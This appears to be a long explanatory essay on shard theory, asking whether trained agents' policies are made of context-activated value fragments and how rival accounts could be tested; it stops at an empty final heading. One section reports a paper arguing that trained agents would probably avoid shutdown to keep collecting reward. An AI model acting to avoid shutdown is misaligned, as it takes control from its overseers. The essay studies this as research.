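# Whether learned agent policies are made of context-activated fragments, and how to test it

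## What shard theory claims about trained agents

Shard theory tries to explain how training gives an agent its values. It comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and is meant to describe humans as well as artificial neural networks. On this account, a trained agent's decisions come from many learned influences, called shards, and the agent does not normally pursue one fixed goal. Each shard becomes active in some situations and stays idle in the rest.

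### Policy, reward and reinforcement

A program learning to play a simple game on a grid might observe where the walls and the coin are at each step, then move one square. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The designer writes a reward function, which in this game gives one point when the program reaches the coin and nothing otherwise.

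At first the weights are random, and the program wanders until it happens to reach the coin. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the moves that led to the point more likely, which is called reinforcement. Suppose the coin was one square to the right and the program had a 25 percent chance of stepping right. The update might raise that chance to 30 percent. It also raises the chance in similar-looking positions, because the program uses the same weights in many positions.

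The reward goes to the training algorithm, which strengthens whatever computation produced the successful moves. The program may represent only walls and coins, not points. The finished program could therefore pursue points, coins, or a particular corner of the grid where coins usually appeared, if it pursues anything.

### The juice shard

Quintin Pope, Alex Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith proposed an answer in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of posts that began that July. The fullest statement, which Pope and Turner gave in September 2022, is about people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, illustrates the idea with friendship. A friend's smile triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke.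 Over time these strengthened thoughts add up to an influence on decisions that favors the friend's company.

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. Most of its fine wiring starts out more or less random, so the genome cannot directly specify a love of friends or a fear of debt. The brain constantly predicts its next inputs and learns from its errors. It also does reinforcement learning, driven by fairly simple reward circuits that the genome specifies.

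Shard theory's worked example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. Suppose an inborn circuit gives reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to pick up a pouch and sip, the circuit fires, and she becomes more likely to grab a pouch the next time one is in view. At this stage she has only reflexes, such as reaching for a pouch in the center of her visual field, so juice behind her back doesn't affect what she does.

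Meanwhile, the baby is building a world model through prediction, which lets her represent juice she cannot see. One day she turns around, sees the pouch, and grabs it by reflex. The reward now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and it ties the turn to "the juice is behind me", a fact in her world model rather than something she sees. Later she acquires a crude planner, which compares courses of action by their predicted results. The influence built up by these rewards then favors any plan that her world model predicts will end in juice. Pope and Turner call the whole collection, from the first reflex to the preference among plans, the juice shard. A single part, such as the reaching reflex, is a subshard.

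The juice shard steers toward juice rather than toward the firing of the sugar circuit. Pope and Turner argue that reinforcement can only strengthen computations that ran, and the baby's computations were about juice pouches, not about setting off its reward circuit. They infer that an adult who likes juice, and who understands the brain well enough, would turn down a wire that stimulates the circuit directly, because life with the wire would contain less juice. They allow that some shards form around pleasure itself, and they offer the whole developmental story as speculation about the kind of process involved, with the details probably wrong.

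Pope and Turner define "context" as the inputs that reach a circuit in the brain, including other thoughts, rather than the outer scene. Two people in the same kitchen can therefore have different shards active, and an onlooker who sees only the kitchen does not see the context. The pieces of a shard share a history but may have different aims. Part of someone's family shard may favor futures in which the family is happy, while another part favors making their mother proud. Pope and Turner guessed that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a thermostat is.

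### Chan's theses and Lang's separate claims

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside the group, summarized shard theory in nine theses, three of which concern how an agent is structured. According to these three, agents are well modeled as made of shards, which are context-activated computations that influence decisions and trace back to past reinforcement. Most shards attach to concepts in the agent's world model, such as juice, and few attach to raw sensations or reward. Active shards "bid" to a planner, meaning that they influence which plan it selects.

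In shard theory, a shard influences the planner in ways that have previously led it to choose plans that suit the shard, but the shard doesn't make plans itself. For example, if recalling juice has often led to a plan to get juice, reinforcement will have strengthened the juice shard's tendency to trigger that memory. Reinforcement doesn't strengthen ways of influencing the planner that have never occurred.

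Four of Chan's other six theses are that the reward function is a poor guide to what an agent ends up optimizing, that shards that are more goal-directed gain control over time, that an agent's values depend heavily on its training path and little on its architecture, and that developers can reliably shape those values through the reward schedule. The other two are that goal misgeneralization (competent pursuit of a goal other than the one training was meant to teach) is not a separate problem for alignment, and that the theory describes people well.

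Chan liked the theory's ambition but doubted that shards were the right level of analysis. The theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying shards in a given agent. It also did not specify what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has, or how the planner combines them. LessWrong is the forum where most of this work appeared, and the January 2026 version of its reference page, *Shard Theory*, still defines shards only verbally, as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations" in brains and artificial networks. The definition also allows for shards far more complex than the thermostat, including ones intelligent enough to negotiate with one another.

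In January 2023, Leon Lang separated shard theory into individual claims, having noticed that people, Lang included, wanted to agree or disagree with it as a whole. Many of these claims don't depend on agents being made of shards. For example, someone can believe that people learn most of their values within their own lifetime, or that the details of training matter more than the reward function alone, without having any view about what agents are made of.

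The claims that involve shards build on each other. The first is the definition of a shard, which Lang pointed out only names certain computations inside an agent and so predicts nothing yet. The second is that most shards are inactive most of the time and that the active ones work largely independently. The third is that shards use a world model to pursue coherent plans together. The fourth and most speculative is that late in training the shards may reflect, bargain and merge into something that acts on one consistent utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Lang tentatively accepted the definition as a description of what reinforcement produces, and was undecided about the other three.

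The claim about sparse, independent shards is definite enough to write down. Let each shard *i* add an amount *b_i*(*a*) to the score of every possible action *a*, with the amount near zero when the shard is inactive. The probability of an action is then

P(*a*) = exp(Σ_i *b_i*(*a*)) / Σ_a′ exp(Σ_i *b_i*(*a*′)),

where the denominator runs over all the available actions *a*′ and makes the probabilities sum to one. Say the baby can either reach for the juice or turn to a friendly adult. The juice shard adds 2 to reaching and another shard adds 1 to turning. The baby reaches with probability *e*²/(*e*² + *e*), about 73 percent. If someone hides the pouch and the juice shard falls silent, the figure drops to 27 percent. Pope and Turner never committed themselves to this formula, and a real planner would complicate it, but it shows what the parts would have to be like for the word "parts" to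 carry weight: each contributes its own amount, and removing one leaves the contributions of the others as they were.

### The rival accounts

The oldest rival to shard theory is the rational-agent model, in which an agent pursues a single utility function nearly optimally in every situation. People who apply this model to trained systems often derive the utility function from the reward. The usual argument for the model, as John Wentworth puts it in *Why Subagents?* (2019), relies on coherence theorems. Under various assumptions, these theorems prove that a system either behaves as if it maximized some utility function or wastes resources it could have kept. Pope rejects this model for trained networks. In a June 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host described the alternative as "a mishmash of contextually activated desires", and Pope argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 does not have the goal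 of predicting text accurately, although its training rewarded accurate prediction.

Subagent models divide the agent into parts that are themselves roughly rational. In Wentworth's version, the agent is a committee whose members must all consent to any change. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. No utility function over toppings describes this behavior, yet nobody can exploit the committee through a cycle of trades. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any consistent set of preferences over finitely many options, including preferences that depend on how the agent reached its current state.

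Four years later, Wentworth withdrew part of the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In its example, the two committee members both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy last and the other ranks it first. The first member blocks any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and the second blocks any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Both do better if they agree beforehand to give up these vetoes with probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Once they have signed enough such contracts, the committee acts as a single utility maximizer. The argument is informal, and it assumes that the members expect the same trades and can bind themselves to the contracts. Where it holds, a subagent model describes a stage on the way to a single rational agent. Under the last of the claims that Lang separated out, shards have a similar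 endpoint.

Steven Byrnes's learning-and-steering model is about brains, and it divides them differently from how shard theory divides agents. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, assigns more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, to a Learning Subsystem whose outputs start as noise and become useful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a Steering Subsystem that the genome largely specifies. The Steering Subsystem sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem, which is why a squirrel's cortex learns to help it bury nuts and a human's does not. It can also act alone. For example, mice seem to have an inborn detector for approaching birds that directly triggers an inborn routine for running away. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* credits Byrnes with a remarkable synthesis of the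 neuroscience literature.

The rival view that assumes the least structure treats the agent as a bag of heuristics, meaning many shallow rules with no shared goal or plan. The baby is this kind of agent before she has a world model.

| Account | What the parts are | Whether the parts have goals | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | One utility function and a near-optimal search for ways to satisfy it | One goal for the whole agent | Often assumed to match the reward; the model itself does not require it |
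| Subagents | Several roughly rational agents that bargain, vote or veto | Yes, each has its own | Learned or inborn, depending on the version |
| Learning and steering | A large learner and a smaller, mostly inborn guide | The guide supplies drives; explicit goals arise from the two together | Experience for the learner, the genome for the guide |
| Bag of heuristics | Many shallow rules | No | Training, or whatever else wrote the rules |
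| Shard theory | Context-activated influences that share a world model and a planner | Some do; many are closer to reflexes | Past reinforcement |

The rows are less distinct than they look in a table. Chan had distinguished shards from subagents because shards can lie dormant and need not be rational. Kaj Sotala replied that subagents can lie dormant too. Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* supports this. It describes parts that send competing bids to a selection mechanism in the brain, with reinforcement changing how much weight each bid gets. Some of these parts compare outcomes, while others are plain habits, such as reaching for the phone when bored. A threat system has little influence during a quiet dinner but takes over when a predator comes through the window. In a separate definition, Sotala even allows that a "subagent" may be a passive set of beliefs that the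 same system consults at different times. Chan conceded that Sotala's model is closer to shard theory than to the subagent models the comparison was meant to cover.

Byrnes also objected to how Chan distinguished the two views. Chan had written that the steering part contains ready-made drives such as disgust, whereas shard theory allows only inborn rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions. Byrnes more or less accepts that restriction. Byrnes takes the facial reaction of disgust to be inborn, but the concept of disgust and most of the situations that trigger it to be learned. Pope and Turner borrowed their assumption about random initial wiring from Byrnes. Their remaining disagreement with Byrnes is mostly about how much the inborn part specifies, especially social instincts, and it concerns brains more than what a trained network is made of.

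Shard theory seems to differ more from the rational-agent model, but it is hard to say what observations would distinguish the two. A program with a perfect planner and the single goal of getting as much juice as possible would reach for a pouch in front of it, turn around for one behind it, and search the cupboards if there were none in the room. Someone could describe each of these behaviors as a part with its own trigger, and the list would fit the program's behavior exactly, because such a list can be made to fit any policy. Pope and Turner's definition also requires a shard to have grown out of past reinforcement, which is why they would not expect people to have one that makes them timid near tall sunflowers. But reinforcement might have produced the single-goal program too. It is therefore unclear whether a report that a trained agent is made of context-activated parts is a discovery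 about the agent or only a way of describing it.

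## Why any policy can be cut into context-triggered fragments

The juice-seeking program fits a list of triggered parts because every agent does, and a much simpler agent is enough to show why. This agent sits on a line at position *x*, with a target at zero. It makes a single push *u*, which moves it to *x* + *u*, and it is only strong enough for pushes between −1 and 1. It picks the push that minimizes

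(*x* + *u*)² + *u*².

The first term is the squared distance that remains after the push, and the second is the penalty for effort. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to *u*, 2(*x* + *u*) + 2*u*, equals zero, which gives *u* = −*x*/2. So the agent covers half the distance to the target, unless it is more than 2 away. Then half the distance exceeds its maximum push, so it pushes toward zero at full strength. At *x* = 1 it pushes by −0.5, and at *x* = 5 by −1.

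A cost function is a utility function with the sign reversed, so this agent is just what the rational-agent model describes. Yet its whole policy comes down to three rules:

- If *x* is below −2, push by 1.
- If *x* is between −2 and 2, push by −*x*/2.
- If *x* is above 2, push by −1.

Each rule is a fragment, meaning a piece of a policy together with the situations in which it applies. A fragment may or may not have a goal, and it can have any origin. A reflex agent with only these three rules, and no cost function or calculation of consequences, would make the same push as the optimizer at every position.

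### Every policy is a table

In principle, a table can represent any policy, with one row per situation giving the agent's action. If the agent acts partly at random, each row gives the probabilities of the actions. If it has a memory, each row stands for a history of observations. For most agents the table would be far too long to write down, but it exists, and any way of grouping its rows divides the policy into context-triggered fragments.

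Suppose the pushing agent can only occupy the whole-number positions from −4 to 4. Its table then has nine rows, which can be sorted into groups in 21,147 ways. One way gives the three rules above, another separates the odd positions from the even ones, and a third puts each position in its own group. All 21,147 reproduce the agent's behavior exactly, because grouping the rows doesn't change what is in them.

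The formula for shard theory from the previous section is more specific about how the parts combine, since each active shard adds to the scores of the actions, but it still fits any policy that gives every action some chance. We can make it fit by inventing one shard for each row, active only in that row, that adds the logarithm of each action's probability to that action's score. For the baby who reaches for the juice 73 percent of the time and turns to the adult 27 percent of the time, this shard adds −0.31 to the score for reaching and −1.31 to the score for turning, and the formula gives back the same percentages.

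These invented shards are sparse and independent, because only one is active at a time and deleting it changes the agent's behavior in a single situation. So even "sparse, independent, context-activated influences" describes every such policy if the number of influences is unlimited.

### The pieces inside a network

An observer chooses the groups in a table and could have chosen others. Many neural networks seem to offer a less arbitrary division, because their pieces come from the network's own structure. The standard example is a network of rectified linear units. Each unit, or neuron, computes *z*, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The neuron is on when *z* is positive and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the network's output is a linear function of its input, plus a constant.

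*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function. A network with *N* neurons has at most 2^*N* linear regions, since each corresponds to a pattern of active neurons.

Two neurons are enough to compute the pushing agent's policy:

*u* = 1 − relu(*x*/2 + 1) + relu(*x*/2 − 1).

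| Position | relu(*x*/2 + 1) | relu(*x*/2 − 1) | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | Off | Off | 1 |
| Between −2 and 2 | On | Off | 1 − (*x*/2 + 1) = −*x*/2 |
| Above 2 | On | On | 1 − (*x*/2 + 1) + (*x*/2 − 1) = −1 |

Two neurons allow four on/off patterns, but the fourth can't occur because *x* would have to be both below −2 and above 2. The other three correspond to the three rules, so the optimizer, the reflex agent and the network behave identically on every input. A researcher who examined the network could correctly identify three contexts, each with a distinct pattern of activity, but this wouldn't show that the network was a bundle of reflexes rather than an optimizer.

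This holds for networks of any size. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that every network of rectified linear units computes a continuous function made of linear pieces, and that for any such function, some network of this type computes it. Networks with smoother units don't have exact linear regions, but they can still be described by tables.

A network with random weights, which has never been trained toward a goal or reward, has about as many linear regions as a trained one. If these regions were anything like shards, one would expect training to create them. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) tested networks learning to recognize handwritten digits, counting the neurons' on/off patterns in two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images. Before training, the count in each slice was about half the square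 of the number of neurons, or roughly 1,800 patterns for a network with 60 neurons. During training it fell slightly and then recovered. Even networks that had to memorize random data ended up with about as many patterns as they started with.

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) made similar measurements on agents in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks of 32 to 192 neurons, in 18 configurations with five random starts each, to control four simulated bodies, including a running half-cheetah and a swimmer. They then counted how often the fully trained agent's path through an episode crossed from one linear region into another, and repeated the count along the same path for earlier versions of the network.

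Cohan and colleagues had expected training to create smaller regions where the agent spends its time, since smaller regions allow finer control. The number of boundary crossings along the trained agent's path rose by only about 50 percent, so the untrained network already had about two-thirds as many boundaries there. Regions were about as dense along paths produced by random actions, which the trained agent had little reason to visit. They concluded that training mostly adjusts what the network does at its existing level of complexity. The tasks were nearly all cyclic locomotion and the networks were small, though a lunar-landing task gave a similar result.

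These results suggest that linear regions would be poor candidates for shards, though Pope and Turner never proposed them as such. A juice shard would have to span a great many regions to cover every angle and lighting in which juice might appear. Someone would then have to decide which regions belong together, which is the same choice that the table left unresolved.

### Optimal control as a list of rules

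The pushing agent's problem is the smallest member of a family of problems that control engineers solve routinely. In these problems, the next state of a system is a linear function of its current state and the control input, the controller minimizes a sum of squares, and states and inputs must stay within linear limits. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) shows how to compute the optimal policy for such a system, whether the controller plans over a fixed number of steps or indefinitely. The policy is always continuous and piecewise linear.

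At any state, some of the limits restrict the controller and others make no difference. As long as the same limits restrict it, the best plan solves a set of linear equations, so the plan changes linearly with the state. A new region begins where a limit starts or stops mattering. In the example, the agent is strong enough in the middle of the line that neither limit matters. On the left, the upper limit of 1 restricts it, and on the right, the lower limit of −1 does.

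Engineers make practical use of this. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of the system to predict the results of possible plans, picks the best plan, carries out its first step, and then plans again. Such a controller is a planner in the full sense, but it can be too slow for fast machinery. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) describes the usual workaround, which is to solve the problem in advance for every state and store the solution as a list of regions with a linear rule for each. The controller then looks up its current region and applies the rule. It behaves exactly as before, but no longer predicts or compares anything. Karg and Lucia proved that networks of rectified linear units, of a size one can calculate beforehand, can represent any such list exactly. An optimizer, a list of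 rules and a network can therefore produce the same behavior for this whole family of controllers.

The stored list can become very long, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of limits and with how far ahead the controller plans. For example, if the pushing agent plans two pushes to minimize their total cost, its plan has five regions instead of three, with boundaries at 5/3 and 3 on either side of zero. The first push still follows three rules, but with slightly different numbers. It is −0.6*x* up to a distance of 5/3 from zero, and a full push beyond that. A long list of context-dependent rules therefore doesn't show that an agent lacks foresight, since planning further ahead can make the list longer. The length of the list also depends on whether it covers only the next action or the whole plan.

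### Pieces of cognition and pieces of value

In a discussion below the summary of the nine theses, Chan wrote that one can "almost always chunk up an agent's policy into lots of policy fragments". Chan was replying to a commenter who said that much of shard theory seemed obvious from personal experience and gave the example of someone reading Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. The reader comes to associate each step with the next, and so acquires a chain of small, context-triggered procedures that can later be adapted to other proofs. Chan agreed that agents consist of fragments in this sense, but thought this didn't favor shard theory over its rivals, because the rational-agent model allows it too.

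Chan thought shard theory was distinctive because it also claimed that the pieces have different values. The steps in Cantor's proof are pieces of cognition, which can serve any purpose for which a person needs the proof. Pope and Turner's examples, such as a juice shard or a candy shard, are pieces of value, each favoring a different outcome. Chan doubted the claim about values because it didn't match Chan's own inner experience. That is weak evidence, particularly about artificial networks, but the distinction between cognition and value is useful even if Chan's introspection is unreliable.

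The pushing agent's three rules are clearly pieces of cognition, because they trigger in different places and prescribe different actions but all bring the agent closer to zero with reasonable effort. An agent with pieces of value might instead head for a target at 3 when it starts on the right and a target at −3 when it starts on the left. Even that behavior would only suggest pieces of value, because a single cost function with low points at both targets would also produce it. Utility functions can fit such behavior as flexibly as lists of fragments can.

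Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher, raised a related problem in a comment on Pope and Turner's account of human values. Roger compared their developmental story to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which one component proposes moves and another estimates how good a position is. Shard theory seems to replace the second component with a collection of shards, but that component is already a neural network. Neural networks often learn context-dependent things, and Roger expected AlphaGo's value network to be very context-dependent.

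Roger therefore asked whether sharding is a way to describe what networks do in terms people can understand, or a claim about which kind of network the value component is. A way of describing networks can be more or less helpful but not false, whereas a claim about the kind of network requires someone to say which networks are not shard-like. Roger considered one possible distinguishing feature, that different parts of the value network might have trouble reflecting on each other, but found it weak because people don't do much of that kind of reflection either.

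Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, later complained that shard theory was not even a hypothesis, and that its literal content mostly restated the common assumption that networks are sets of heuristics. Turner's reply leaned toward the second of Roger's readings. Turner had always understood that assumption to mean an ensemble of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory is about heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence, and about the order in which they form. This excludes some networks, but it doesn't yet give a way to tell whether a particular network's heuristics interlock in the right way.

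### What would make a decomposition informative

A decomposition is informative about an agent if it could have failed. One requirement is that it have few pieces relative to the number of situations it covers. Three rules that cover infinitely many positions on a line meet this requirement, but nine rules for nine positions just restate the table. The boundaries also add to the length of the description, so a rule whose trigger takes a page to state saves little. Whether a decomposition is economical also depends on the alternative descriptions. The three rules are short, but "minimize (*x* + *u*)² + *u*² within your strength" is about as short, and it also explains why the boundaries lie at −2 and 2.

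Those boundaries should also stay the same when the method of finding them changes in ways that don't affect behavior. On/off patterns easily fail this test. Suppose we add a third neuron, relu(*x*), to the pushing network with an output weight of zero. The network makes the same pushes, but it now has four on/off patterns, because the new neuron switches at zero and splits the middle one. Hanin and Rolnick separate patterns from linear regions for this sort of reason, and proved that a network never has more linear regions than patterns.

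Linear regions are more robust, but the training method affects them too. Cohan and colleagues trained some networks to imitate agents that had already learned to run, instead of training them by reward. The imitators crossed far fewer regions, and their region density didn't show the usual rise. Their paths were also shorter, so the imitation was imperfect and some of the difference may reflect behavior. Still, a boundary that moves when the same skill is taught differently is hard to count as a division in the agent's values.

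A piece identified in one set of situations should also help predict the agent's behavior in others. Suppose a researcher has watched the pushing agent only between −1 and 1 and has found the rule "push by −*x*/2". The rule correctly predicts a push of −0.75 at 1.5, but at 5 it predicts −2.5, while the agent pushes by −1. New situations can also distinguish an optimizer from the reflex agent, even though their lists of fragments were identical in the original one. If someone doubles the agent's strength, an optimizer that takes the new limit into account will follow the half-distance rule out to a distance of 4, while the reflex agent will still switch to a push of 1 at a distance of 2.

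Several apparent fragments can also come from one reused computation. Montúfar and colleagues note that layers of a deep network can map different parts of the input space to the same internal values. For example, a layer that replaces two coordinates with their absolute values folds the plane so that its four quadrants lie on top of each other. Later layers then apply the same computation to all four. A list of linear regions would include separate fragments for each quadrant, even though a single computation produces them.

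The remaining requirement is that each piece can be removed without disturbing the rest, and here the three agents differ, even though they behave identically. Deleting one rule from the reflex agent's list leaves the other two unchanged. Removing the network's second neuron has a fairly local effect. The agent no longer caps its push on the right, so at *x* = 5 it tries to push by −2.5, but its behavior to the left of 2 stays the same. Removing the first neuron leaves only the leftmost rule intact. The agent then pushes right by 1 at every position up to 2, and beyond that it pushes away from the target, harder the farther away it is. The optimizer has no separate rules to delete, and moving its target from 0 to 3 shifts all three pieces of its behavior at once, with the boundaries now at 1 and 5.

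None of these requirements is enough alone. The invented shards, one for each row of a table, can each be removed cleanly, but there are as many shards as situations, and none applies to a new one. The optimizer's cost function is short and carries over to new situations, but the three rules derived from it can't be removed separately. A decomposition that met all four requirements in a trained network would reveal something about the network's internals as well as its behavior, though researchers might still find more than one circuit-level explanation that fits.

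Finding a few reusable, separable parts in a policy, each triggered by context, would not show that the parts are shards. Many chess programs have used a stored book of openings and a separate database of endgames. The stage of the game determines when each applies, both work in game after game, and a programmer can delete either without touching the other. But both serve the single aim of winning. To show that a network contains pieces of value, a researcher would have to find parts that favor different outcomes, and show that changing the strength of one part changes which outcome the agent pursues when it can't have both.

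## What each account must predict to be testable

Utility functions can fit any behavior, just as lists of fragments can. For any policy, we can define a utility function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy maximizes this function perfectly, even if it makes a robot spin in place until its battery dies. This is like positing one shard for each row of a table, since the utility function is the same table with a 1 next to each action the agent takes.

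Calling an agent a utility maximizer or a collection of shards doesn't rule out any behavior. Either account becomes testable only when its supporters add enough detail to predict what an agent will do in cases they haven't seen.

### Goals and planning methods

The rational-agent model is more realistic if the agent can make mistakes, but then an observer has to infer both what the agent wants and how well it pursues it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot separate the two from behavior alone, even with a preference for simple explanations. They wrote about inferring people's goals, but the main argument applies to any agent.

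In this setup, the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so further watching would add nothing. An explanation of the policy π combines a reward function *R*, which represents the goal, with a planning method *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planning method contains all the agent's skill and biases, and it need not be sensible. The explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π.

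It follows at once that every reward function fits every policy, because one possible planning method ignores the reward function and always returns π. For the agent that pushes itself toward zero, at least four explanations fit:

- It has no goal, and its planning method is just the three rules. This makes it a bag of heuristics.
- It wants to push exactly as the three rules prescribe, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This makes it a perfectly rational agent with an odd goal.
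- It wants to avoid exactly those pushes, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- It wants to be near zero without much effort, and it plans well.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the odder ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for any explanation that fits, a short extra instruction, "apply the method to the reward," produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The first three explanations each consist of the policy plus a short wrapper, such as "ignore the reward" or "give one point for doing what the policy does," so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

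We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and change the planning method to reverse it back, the behavior stays the same and the program is only slightly longer.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these wrappers are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Mindermann and Armstrong also considered whether penalizing slow programs would help. An agent that is rewarded for following its own policy seems slow, because it has to run the policy once for every action it considers. But its planning method can check for reward functions of this form and run the policy only once, so the penalty hardly matters.

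Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the explanation people would accept for human behavior is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument for this conjecture is informal, and it matters less for simple agents, because an explanation like "stay near zero without much effort" is short and so are the alternatives.

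If an observer could assume that the agent was perfectly rational, watching it in enough different environments would largely reveal its goal. Without an assumption about rationality, no number of environments is enough. Yet people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Anyone who compares accounts of trained agents needs such assumptions too, and should state them before the experiment.

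Another possibility is to look inside the agent. In Mindermann and Armstrong's example, opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win.

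If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she calls when that chance is high or when it is low. But this works only if the variable labeled "probability of winning" represents that probability. The variables in a trained network have no labels, so researchers have to establish what each one represents.

### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

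*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) led to an argument about what a good prediction of a trained agent's behavior requires. Krakovna and Kramar assumed that an agent learns a goal during training, and that this goal is a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. They defined the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in the situations it met during training are optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end. They then assumed that the agent's goal is drawn at random from this set, with every member equally likely.

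From this they predicted that an agent given the option to shut down in a new situation will avoid it under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set, where *n* is the number of other new states the agent can keep returning to. With nine such states, that is 90 percent. Suppose that shutting down is best under one of the goals. Swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of the *n* states gives another goal in the set, because training involved neither state. Under this altered goal, staying on is better, since the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. Each goal under which shutdown is best therefore has *n* counterparts under which it isn't. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about later rewards, and that it can't get back to any situation from training.

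The words "probable" and "predictive" in the title follow a distinction made by Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher. A claim about an agent's objective is probable if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have such an objective. It is predictive if knowing a system's objective and how it behaved in training lets us predict important aspects of its behavior in new situations.

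Turner, whose earlier theorems on power-seeking the paper extends, objected in an online discussion that the paper's assumptions were not probable. Turner saw no reason to expect a network to represent a reward function internally and maximize it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, replied that the result doesn't need anything inside the network labeled "reward," because an agent can act optimally for some reward function however it works inside. Filan compared this to an object's momentum, which is conserved even if the object is labeled with the wrong momentum. Filan added that an agent might still be optimal for some reward function even if several factors influence its decisions.

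Turner granted that one can nearly always explain behavior afterwards as maximizing some reward function, but thought the relevant question was which hypothesis had given the observed behavior a high probability beforehand. Turner's example was an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The training-compatible set doesn't constrain behavior outside those mazes, so it includes goals such as reaching the bottom-left square whenever the maze is new. Under a random draw from this set, almost any particular behavior is unlikely, including what the agent actually did. Turner had instead predicted that the agent would develop motivations tied to obvious correlates of past reward, which would draw it toward the corner and toward cheese. The agent's behavior fit this prediction better.

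Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set alone doesn't predict how a network will generalize. The paper's narrower claim was that one can predict a tendency to seek power without knowing the particular goal. Turner accepted this and clarified that the objection was to the probability of the assumptions, not to what followed from them.

Turner's standard of comparison seems right, but the maze example counts mainly against the random draw. Someone who favors the rational-agent model could also expect agents to learn goals that correlate with past reward, and would then have made much the same prediction with a single utility function. To Krakovna, the "motivations" in Turner's hypothesis looked like a broader kind of training-compatible goal, and because Turner hadn't defined the word, it was hard to tell whether the two views conflicted. Krakovna had read nothing that ruled out shards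 being contextually activated subagents with utility functions, and asked whether a shard was a policy, a utility function restricted to a context, or some other mathematical object.

Turner answered that the hypothesis was informal but the predictions were definite enough to grade, and agreed that shard theory needed more precision. This is a fair defense of the maze prediction, but it doesn't help anyone else derive the next one, because people with different intuitions about motivations could derive different predictions from the same theory.

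### What reinforcement history rules out

Pope and Turner used reinforcement history to rule out a shard for timidity near tall sunflowers. In another discussion, Turner applied the same reasoning to well-known experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. He argued that such a man strongly activates shards for deference because deferring to similar people has been rewarded before. If ordinary people were especially deferential around chihuahuas, that would count against the theory.

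No rival account predicts deference to chihuahuas either, so the example shows that shard theory rules something out, but not that it predicts better. Comparing two agents with the same reward function but different reinforcement histories would be more useful. Developers can record every training update to a network, whereas nobody has a complete record of a person's history.

Jacob Drori has proposed a definition of a shard that would use such records. Drori treats a shard's computations as directions in the space of the network's weights, and groups past reinforcement events by whether they changed the weights in similar ways. To find the groups, Drori suggests training a sparse autoencoder on the weight updates from reinforcement learning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of patterns and reconstructs each input by combining a few of them. Each pattern would be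 a shard.

The proposal is only a sketch, and Drori listed several practical problems. Storing the updates takes a lot of memory, the autoencoder might be too large to train, and a small number of patterns might not be enough to reconstruct an update. The last problem makes the definition testable, because if no small dictionary of patterns could reconstruct the updates, the network would have no shards in this sense. Even if a dictionary worked well, its patterns might not be pieces of value, since updates that taught a network to add numbers could also form a pattern.

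### Scoring predictions

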